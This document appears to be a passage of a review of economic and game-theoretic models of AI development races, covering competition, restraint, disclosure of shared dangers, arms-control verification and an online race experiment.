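The middle region is like a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms would rather both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the same effective hazard in which one firm is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If its rival always races, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing too, but only 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing.

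In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, pacing requires the leader to give up its lead. The leader waits while the firm behind races to catch up, and then both move along the threshold together.

Whether firms slow down also depends on how far they have already gone. With a hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that two equally advanced firms above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it takes longer, the lost growth and the danger during the pause outweigh the benefit of pausing, and the firms keep racing. Starting late can therefore rule out restraint that would have worked earlier.

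Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. Safety progress helps because a firm that keeps to a fast-rising threshold gives up less growth. But when the risk is zero at the threshold and grows steadily beyond it, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can therefore race unobserved during the lag. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that the rival can never close, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

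The last column of the table shows the longest lag that pacing can survive. It is 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, where the danger does less to discourage cheating. Above the upper cutoff, the lag doesn't matter, because racing would be a bad choice even if the rival never noticed.

However high the danger, though, restraint is not guaranteed, because with any lag, mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium. If two firms are level and one slows down alone, the other's pace still determines the danger, so the slower firm loses profit and gains no safety.

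Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models. Visibility helps in their model because a firm can respond to what it sees. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where each team makes a single decision, seeing a close rival could instead lead a team to abandon its precautions.

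More visibility is not always better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a companion model in which a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because beyond it each knows that its own stop would persuade the other to stop too. If firms are slow to detect a stop, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. In one example, racing for ever becomes self-enforcing, and disaster certain, if a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to detect that its rival has stopped.

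Each firm may also worry that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. With the same payoffs, which make endless racing very harmful to both, that chance can be enough for both to stop immediately if the average detection lag is longer than about 2.3 units of time. If the lag is between 0.56 and 2.3, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. With this shorter lag, each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, but if both wait, neither stops. Below 0.56, each firm would detect a stop soon enough that one can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow.

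The time available to respond can also shrink. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to pause while their stocks of computing power keep growing. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years it would need less than six, because a secret programme could use far more computing power, so the leader must keep improving its monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, both countries are better off with the agreement until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

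### How much of the speed comes from competition

Fudenberg and Koh show when restraint is possible but do not estimate how far companies exceed the pace they would choose together. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates this for a hypothetical "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each of three companies chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company wipes out what all three have at stake.

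Delay has a benefit in the model because safety knowledge accumulates with time. A company accepts another month of delay if the month reduces the total hazard by enough, and Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, the hurdle is 0.25 per cent a month, which is simply the discount rate *r*. For one of *N* racing companies it is

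*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values the result is about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

The difference has two causes. Each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the other two companies would bear the rest of the loss. This externality adds 0.5 percentage points to the hurdle. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 points, because each month of delay gives rivals a better chance of winning.

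| Three companies | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

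The 37-month figure comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The common rule nearly halts capability research, but AI still advances because computing power doubles every six months and grows nearly 3,000-fold over the period.

How much of the extra risk is due to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but if the externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent. The two forces multiply each other because a company that ignores most of the danger it creates responds more strongly to every reward for speed.

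These inputs are judgements about a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 per cent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chooses a value of κ that makes the companies race at that speed. The racing row is therefore an assumption, and the size of the contest's contribution to the hurdle is largely an assumption too. The model does calculate how much the companies would slow down under other arrangements.

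That calculation also depends on the same example's judgement that a regime of safety checks would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. If people learned nothing more about safety over time, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and neither the racing companies nor anyone setting a common rule would choose it.

Gan also reruns the model with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8 per cent and, by the same arrival formula, lengthens the takeoff period to about 48 months rather than 69. A racing company's hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, which is about seven times the common rule's. Removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap, and the average over the two orders falls from 65 to 44 per cent. Companies still go too fast for their own joint interest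 in this version, but the contest is no longer the main reason. Below a risk of about 12 per cent, the externality and ordinary impatience are enough to push companies past the assumed speed without any contest.

### More companies, one careful company, and open research

In Gan's baseline, more competitors make the race faster. Two companies put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four or five, the research share reaches its ceiling of 95 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 81 per cent. The baseline assumes that the number of companies does not affect the total danger at a given speed. If each new company adds its own danger, individual companies may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

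If one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful about a firm that can firmly commit to caution, because in their model its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps without winning, and by speeding up if it is small. At Gan's baseline values the two effects cancel, so only a large act of restraint changes what rivals do.

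Requiring more safety work helps, but companies offset some of the benefit. If all three must put 25 per cent of their computing power into safety instead of 5, they raise capability research to 75 per cent, and the risk falls to 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every company published all its capability findings immediately, they would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, without any agreement on speed. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would move the whole industry forward, so the company would weigh all the danger this added against the time it saved. This requires much more openness than Fudenberg and Koh's model, where rivals see how capable a system is but do not receive the research behind it. Gan recognises that real publication comes late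 and leaves some research private, both of which bring back the reward for speed. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

### Deploying at a loss

A darker result comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025. In its model, two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost *I* and has a probability π of obtaining a safe AGI worth *V*. If the AGI is not safe, both states suffer a catastrophe of size *D*. When the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

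Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better when π*V* is greater than *I*. But deployment is worth its full expected cost only if π*V* is greater than *I* + (1 − π)*D*. The paper calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where states hurry to deploy even though they expect a net loss.

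Suppose *I* is 6, π is 0.6 and *D* is 100. A state would rather lead than follow once *V* exceeds 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds about 77. At a value of 50, the leader expects to lose 16 and the follower 40. Each state therefore rushes to lead, although both would lose nothing if neither deployed. Doubling the size of the catastrophe raises the second threshold to about 143 and leaves the first at 10, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the suicide region.

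Like Hunter Ash, the paper contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The prospect of a more destructive war makes a state more reluctant to strike first, but the prospect of a worse AI catastrophe does not make it more reluctant to deploy, because holding back gives no protection if the rival goes ahead. For the same reason, the paper predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. Governments could require developers to post collateral and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate, or could guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example above, that share would have to be about 47 per cent to delay deployment until deploying benefited the two states combined.

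States race even harder when they trust their own caution more than their rivals'. If a state thinks its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 per cent chance, keeping the rival from going first is worth 10 to it. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the state would rather deploy a worthless AGI than let the rival deploy one.

All of this assumes that somebody is about to deploy. Each state compares going first with going second, but not with both states waiting. The paper defends this by saying that it describes a race already under way. Yet it also assumes that AGI becomes safer with more research time, so a delay by both states would improve the odds for each. The comparison behind the suicide region leaves out the option of waiting to see whether the rival also waits.

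### Developers who copy success

In the models so far, players calculate their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead simulates a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Developers meet in races with many rounds. Those who ignore safety go *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* they suffer a disaster and lose everything they have gained.

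In a short race, where the final prize matters far more than income along the way, two safe developers split the prize. An unsafe developer beats a safe one, and two unsafe developers split the prize but reach it sooner. Developers as a group do better when all of them are safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safe behaviour spreads through the population only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe developer also profits from every safe one it meets. If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When *p* is between them, developers learn to take risks that leave all of them worse off.

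Below 0.33, taking the risk is the better choice in the model, partly because it counts only the developers' own payoffs. The result therefore has little bearing on a disaster that would harm everyone else. In the basic version, the disaster strikes only the careless developer, but Han and colleagues find the same zones when the racers share the loss. In very long races, income along the way matters more than the final prize, and developers may instead be more cautious than is best for them as a group.

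In this basic model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the same race on networks. Arranging developers on a grid, where each has the same number of neighbours, barely changes the results. When a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that a regulator might influence a whole industry through a few well-connected developers. But their simulations use populations of hundreds or more, so this is weak evidence about a race among a handful of companies.

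### When danger restrains a race

In these models, sharing a danger is not enough to make rivals careful. Fudenberg and Koh's firms race when the hazard is low, and Gan's companies accept far more risk than they would choose together. But in most of the models, greater danger favours restraint. Racing disappears from Fudenberg and Koh's main model when the hazard exceeds the upper cutoff, and safe behaviour spreads among Han and colleagues' developers once the risk is high enough. Roussel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for states that make a single choice. Gan's companies show the same effect in reverse, because they speed up when safety research becomes more productive and lose between a quarter and a third of the safety gained.

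The suicide region seems to contradict this mostly because the models differ on whether holding back reduces the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down makes both firms safer, because the danger depends only on the most capable system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the rival deploys anyway, so holding back makes nobody safer. Similarly, when the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. Their model is therefore a better guide when one developer is clearly ahead or when rivals can see and respond to each other's moves. *Strategic Preemption* fits a close race whose last step is quick and hard to see.

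The suicide region's first threshold depends on the chance of a catastrophe, because an unsafe AGI wins no prize, but not on the catastrophe's size. In the example above, if the chance of a safe AGI fell from 60 to 10 per cent, the value at which states rush to deploy would rise from 10 to 60. Even in this model, then, states that thought disaster very likely would wait for a larger prize before rushing to deploy.

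In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know the hazard and exactly where the safety threshold is, but AI developers have no agreed way to measure either. As in the single-decision models, a race can start because just one side underestimates the danger, and more transparency about capabilities would not correct that mistake.

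## Why rivals keep quiet about a danger they share

A race can start because only one side underestimates the danger, so a better-informed rival has a reason to share its evidence. If competition keeps that rival quiet, speaking must put it at some disadvantage that the payoff table for a single decision doesn't include.

### Why silence should give firms away

In 1981 two economists explained why a seller would not stay silent about a product's quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Since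 buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's words, the seller does best to tell the whole truth. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applies essentially the same argument to a salesman who can withhold data but not misreport it, and calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

Suppose three firms sell AI systems, and each has measured the chance that its system will cause an accident that harms the customer. The chances are 1, 4 and 7 per cent. Customers would pay $100 for a perfectly safe system and $10 less for each percentage point of risk, so the systems are worth $90, $60 and $30. Customers know these figures but not which firm each belongs to. If all three firms keep quiet, each can charge the average, $60. The safest firm therefore publishes its results and charges $90. The other two systems are worth $45 on average, so the middle firm publishes too and charges $60.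 Customers then know that the last firm's system is worth $30, even if that firm stays silent.

Competition encourages openness here, because the safest firm wants to stand out. Grossman considered this case fairly obvious and put more work into showing that a monopolist would also disclose everything. The monopoly case better fits a danger that all three systems share, because no firm can stand out as safer. If the danger were small, someone in the industry would have proved it, so a sceptical audience should treat silence across the industry as bad news.

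But customers may not be the right audience. They pay less for a product that might hurt them if they buy it, but a global catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they bought the product, so even a fully informed customer would have little reason to demand a discount. The pressure to disclose would have to come from voters and officials, who can impose rules on every firm.

### How a firm can stay silent

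In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Suppose instead that each AI firm is equally likely to have a risk of 1, 4 or 7 per cent, and that only half of the firms have measured theirs. Customers can't tell a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that has no result, so they will pay $52.50 for any silent firm's system. Firms that find a risk of 1 or 4 per cent still publish, but one that finds 7 per cent keeps quiet and gets $22.50 more than if it had published. Firms can therefore hide bad results more easily when outsiders don't know which tests they have run.

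A law that made firms publish all their test results would end this silence but weaken their reason to test. In the example, a firm that tests and can hide bad results gets $67.50 on average, compared with $52.50 for a firm that doesn't test. If it had to publish everything, it would get $60 on average whether it tested or not. A firm that cared only about the price would then skip any test that cost money, so the law would probably have to require the tests too.

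Firms may also stay silent because disclosure is expensive. Suppose that, in the original three-firm example, proving a system's risk takes an outside audit costing $20 per sale. The safest firm still publishes, because the $70 it keeps after the audit is more than it would get by staying silent. The middle firm would keep only $40, less than the $45 it gets by staying silent alongside the riskiest firm. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) identifies conditions under which costly disclosure by one party makes the others disclose less, and an extra informed party can leave the audience worse off. Companies that all hold evidence of the same danger might each wait for another to publish it if disclosure is expensive.

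Audiences also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A company that has run 200 comparable tests could publish its five best results without lying. A sceptical reader could infer only that the other 195 were no better than the worst of those five.

Finally, someone must be able to check the claims. Anyone can count apples, but nobody has a comparable way to check a claim that a future AI has a 10 per cent chance of escaping human control. Grossman suggests a warranty for products whose quality is hard to prove. A carmaker can promise to pay for breakdowns, and one that offers less than full cover reveals its doubts about the car. But an AI developer cannot make a believable promise to pay for a catastrophe that would ruin it along with its customers.

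### Claims that nobody can check

In Grossman and Milgrom's models, sellers can withhold the truth but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these with "cheap talk" models, in which speakers can say anything without penalty and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an informed speaker may still convey some information this way, but only in broad categories. The more similar the speaker's and listener's preferences are, the more the listener can learn.

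For example, suppose a company knows how dangerous its technology is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The government wants rules whose strictness matches the danger, and the company wants them 10 points laxer. The government can't trust an exact figure, because the company would always understate the danger, but it can trust a cruder report. Suppose the company says "high" when the danger is above 70 and "low" otherwise, and the government responds by setting the strictness at 85 or 35. A company with a danger of 80 would like a strictness of 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it truthfully says "high". One with a danger of 60 would like 50, which is closer to 35, so it truthfully says "low". If the gap between what the two sides want shrinks to 5 points, the company can credibly use three grades, but if it grows to 25 points or more, nothing the company says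 is informative.

Competition can widen this gap. A company that fears losing business to a less regulated rival wants laxer rules than it otherwise would, so it is less able to give a precise warning that anyone will believe. A large company may instead exaggerate the danger if strict rules would hurt its smaller competitors most. Officials who don't know which motive is stronger have to discount both reassurance and alarm.

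States also have trouble sharing information honestly, even when it could prevent a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Suppose two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of the $100 will satisfy both. They could correct these estimates by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that each state also wants a good deal, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight. If a state could win concessions just by making a claim, it would do so whether or not the claim was true, so the other side ignores such claims. Actions that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, are more convincing, but they can also lead to war.

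*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states competing to build superintelligence. It concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, though it puts more weight on a second obstacle, that neither side can commit to keeping a bargain.

### What speakers stand to lose

A company that admits a danger may lose customers, face lawsuits and bring on regulation. The customers may go to a competitor whose product is no safer but who has said nothing. Lawsuits also fall on the company that spoke, because its own statements can help show that it knew of the danger. Regulation usually affects a whole industry, so it need not put that company behind its rivals, but they all have a reason to avoid it. In 2000 the American Hospital Association opposed a Clinton administration proposal to make hospitals report fatal and other serious medical errors.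 If silence unravelled as fully as it does in Grossman's example, the safest hospitals would already have been reporting their errors, and the industry would have had little reason to fight the proposal.

Describing a danger in detail can also reveal capabilities. The most convincing way to show that an AI can break into well-defended computers is to demonstrate it, but a demonstration shows rivals what is possible and may give them clues about how to do it. Fearon gives a military example from 1904, when Russian leaders refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved, and the Russians might have made concessions if they had known this too. But the Russians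 had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

Proposing limits can look like weakness or a trick. A company that is behind would benefit from a pause whether or not it feared AI, so if it proposes one, the leader may suspect it of wanting time to catch up. If the leader proposes the pause, the others may suspect it of protecting its lead. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces a similar tension to Schelling. Both sides in an arms negotiation would benefit from cooperating, but each also wants the best terms for itself, which affects how willing it is to negotiate at all.

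Fearon's account of July 1914 shows how such suspicions can make even a sincere warning ineffective. On 18 July the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but this had little effect in Berlin. Meanwhile, the German chancellor hid how firmly Germany supported Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because openness on either point would have made Germany look like the aggressor. Britain's foreign secretary may not have grasped until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then backing down was harder for everyone.

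People inside an organisation can also keep quiet because each thinks the others disagree. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which he defines as choosing a public preference that differs from one's private preference (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he uses it to explain why some revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition seems weak, so the government looks secure until some minor event makes the opposition appear slightly stronger.

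Ten engineers could all privately think their company should slow down and still say nothing. Two might speak up only after one colleague had, a third only after two, a fourth only after three, and so on up to the tenth, who would wait for the other nine. Nobody would speak first, and each engineer might conclude that the rest were content. If one of the first two became willing to go first, the other would follow, then the third, and eventually all ten would have spoken. The engineers' private opinions are almost identical in the two cases, so their silence is poor evidence that they agree with the company.

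Kuran's theory is hard to test because people hide the opinions it tries to explain, and after a revolution many have a reason to say they always opposed the old government. The theory also applies without a race, since the first engineer to speak risks losing a job or the respect of colleagues either way. Competition adds to that risk only if those colleagues think voicing doubt helps a rival.

### Inspections that reveal too much

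Rivals who agree on limits usually want to verify compliance, but inspections may reveal more than whether a rival is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model one state that might build weapons and another that might monitor it. If the first state opens itself to inspection, the second is more likely to catch it cheating but may also learn how to attack it more effectively. A deal therefore needs inspections thorough enough to deter cheating, yet limited enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

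Suppose that deterring a violation takes a 60 per cent chance of detecting it. If the inspected state is safe up to an 80 per cent chance, the two sides can agree on any level between 60 and 80. If it is safe only up to 40 per cent, no deal will work, although both would prefer one to an arms race. In Coe and Vaynman's model, only this trade-off between detecting violations and keeping the inspected state safe prevents a deal. If inspections revealed nothing but violations, the states could always agree on enough of them, however tempting it was to cheat.

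After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of its weapons programmes because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but because of the obstruction, the inspections never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it needed to know that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which governments could count by spying. Most Cold War agreements likewise limited weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

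Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the inspection problem caused. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that politicians struggle to win domestic support for arms control largely because states refuse the inspections that would satisfy sceptics.

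The trade-off is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick and easy to mistake for something civilian, or when it happens alongside other secrets, so Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. AI looks more like a cyber weapon. An inspector who could tell whether a developer had exceeded a limit on training might also see the methods behind the model, which a competitor would want. Civilian uses add another difficulty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and that states do not want to give up the valuable civilian ones.

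### What talk can achieve in each game

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for a promise that nobody can enforce. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back fails both tests. With the low risks in the payoff table, a side whose rival believes the promise gets 0.9 by breaking it and 0.6 by keeping it, so it will want to be believed even though it will break the promise. Without repetition or enforcement, talk should therefore change little. It can help rivals who deal with each other repeatedly, because each can punish a broken promise later. Farrell and Rabin note that antitrust law discourages competitors from even talking about prices, and they think the concern is justified.

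In a stag hunt, a promise to hold back is self-committing, meaning that a side has reason to keep it if it expects its rival to hold back too. If the risk is 0.5 when one side races and 0.7 when both do, a side whose rival holds back gets 0.6 by doing the same and only 0.5 by racing. But the promise is not self-signalling, because a side that secretly intends to race also gains from being believed. It gets 0.5 if its rival holds back and 0.18 if its rival races. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such promises convey no information. Farrell and Rabin suspected that they would still help. Fearon considers it far-fetched that two or three states would fail to cooperate if coordination were really their only problem.

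Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's argument with students in Barcelona, who played anonymously for money. One player in each pair could send the other a note stating an intended move. In three versions of the stag hunt, pairs reached the best outcome 86 per cent of the time with notes and 13 to 21 per cent of the time without them. The notes worked about as well in the riskiest version, where cooperating paid only if the partner was at least 87.5 per cent likely to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of the notes promised cooperation but only about 10 per cent of the moves were cooperative.

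These results fit the theory well, but the benefit in stag hunts is fragile. When senders had to choose their move before writing the note, behaviour was closer to what Aumann predicted. Charness also describes an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players sent messages. The players promised to cooperate 81 per cent of the time and did so 42 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent without messages.

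The students also knew which game they were playing, whereas AI developers may not know how their rivals see the danger. A developer that thinks disaster unlikely and intends to race regardless still gains if its rival holds back, which gives it a reason to say that it is frightened and will slow down if others do. A developer in a stag hunt would say the same thing, so rivals can't tell the two apart from their statements alone.

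Evidence of the danger can do more than a promise, because it can change whether a rival wants to race. Suppose the risks are really 0.5 and 0.7, but one side underestimates them and intends to race whatever its rival does. If it sees convincing proof of the danger, it no longer wants to start a race. Both sides can then get 0.6 instead of 0.18, if each trusts the other to hold back. In this case keeping quiet causes the harm, so the side with the proof has a selfish reason to share it, unless the proof would reveal too much about its capabilities.

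In a game of chicken, talk can make things worse. Each side wants the other to hold back, so each has a reason to announce that it will race no matter what. If neither backs down, they end up in the race both wanted to avoid.

### Would they speak if they had no rivals?

Some of these reasons for silence have little to do with competition. In the model in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014), a monopolist is less likely to disclose a product's possible harms when more of its customers have never thought about them. Removing an AI company's rivals would weaken only some of its motives for silence.

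| Reason for silence | Without rivals |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits and regulation | Remains |
| Losing customers | Weaker, because customers can only go without |
| Revealing capabilities | Mostly disappears, though criminals could still misuse the details |
| Looking weak or devious when proposing limits | Disappears between rivals |
| Doubters who think they are alone | Remains, but doubt no longer seems to help a rival |
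| Claims that nobody can check | Remains |

Companies may keep quiet about a danger because speaking first would put them behind, or because they fear lawsuits or regulation. Their response to a rule making them all publish their evidence at the same time can help show which motive is stronger. Companies worried about falling behind should support the rule, as the hockey players supported compulsory helmets, while those that mainly fear lawsuits or regulation should oppose it. The second group should also speak more freely once the law protects them from being sued, even if their rivals are as close as ever. The hospitals' opposition to compulsory reporting looks more like fear of lawsuits or regulation. The test would be fairest if the rule let companies keep their technical methods secret, because otherwise the most advanced company might oppose it to protect its lead.

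## Experiments and games

An experimenter can give some participants a rival and others none while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible in a real industry. If the participants with rivals took more risks or hid more of what they knew, competition would be the cause. The existing experiments on AI races come close to this, but they vary the danger, the wording or the players and keep the competition the same. They are therefore better evidence of how people behave in a race than of how competition changes their behavior.

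### A race between two strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them up and paid them according to how they did. The main analysis covers 338 participants. Each played a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. They also earned money each round, in units worth two pence. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the two players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6.

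The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, and companies that tied got 50 each. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Losers faced no setback, however they had played.

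For a race of nine rounds, which is the average length, these rules imply the following expected earnings.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe move against a Safe rival | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 7 |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a player's willingness to take risks, measured beforehand by a choice between six gambles, to affect how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour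 in the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing these results. Its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, so people responded to the danger, but only a little.

The payoffs suggest why, since a single Unsafe move against a rival who never takes a risk wins the whole prize instead of half. Even in the 90 per cent group, one Unsafe move in nine rounds carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Players therefore have a strong reason to play Unsafe occasionally at every risk level, and a rival who sees them do it has a reason to follow. In the 10 per cent group, two players who are always Unsafe earn slightly more than two who are always Safe. Players in this group would vote against a ban on Unsafe development, so they are not in a trap by the hockey players' test.

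### Reacting to the rival

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how behaviour changed during the race. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each circumstance raised or lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice. The table shows coefficients from their fullest model. The last column converts each coefficient into a probability for a player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe.

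| Circumstance | Coefficient | Chance of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The rival played Unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 65% |
| The player is one step further behind | 0.296 | 57% |
| The player opened the race with Unsafe | 0.217 | 55% |

The response to the rival is the best supported of the three, but its size depends on the method. Some pairs may be more reckless than others, so a rival's last move may partly reflect how reckless the pair is. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for such differences, using the type of model they had preregistered, the coefficient for this response fell to 0.282 and was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. The coefficient for the opening move is also not significant by that standard in the fullest model.

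The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. The coefficient of 0.296 applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the model's coefficients add up to a smaller, opposite effect, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler version of the model, which estimates one effect of position for all situations, shows no clear effect.

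All three results are also exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after seeing the data. Searching through enough possible patterns will usually turn up some by chance, so researchers would have to predict these patterns in advance and find them again in another experiment. The regressions also can't show that one move caused the next, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

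In this race, a player's Unsafe choices could not harm the rival, and a player who lost was safe. AI developers worry about a very different danger, a disaster that ruins everyone, including whoever loses the race. The experiment can't show whether people would still copy a rival's risky move when facing that kind of danger.

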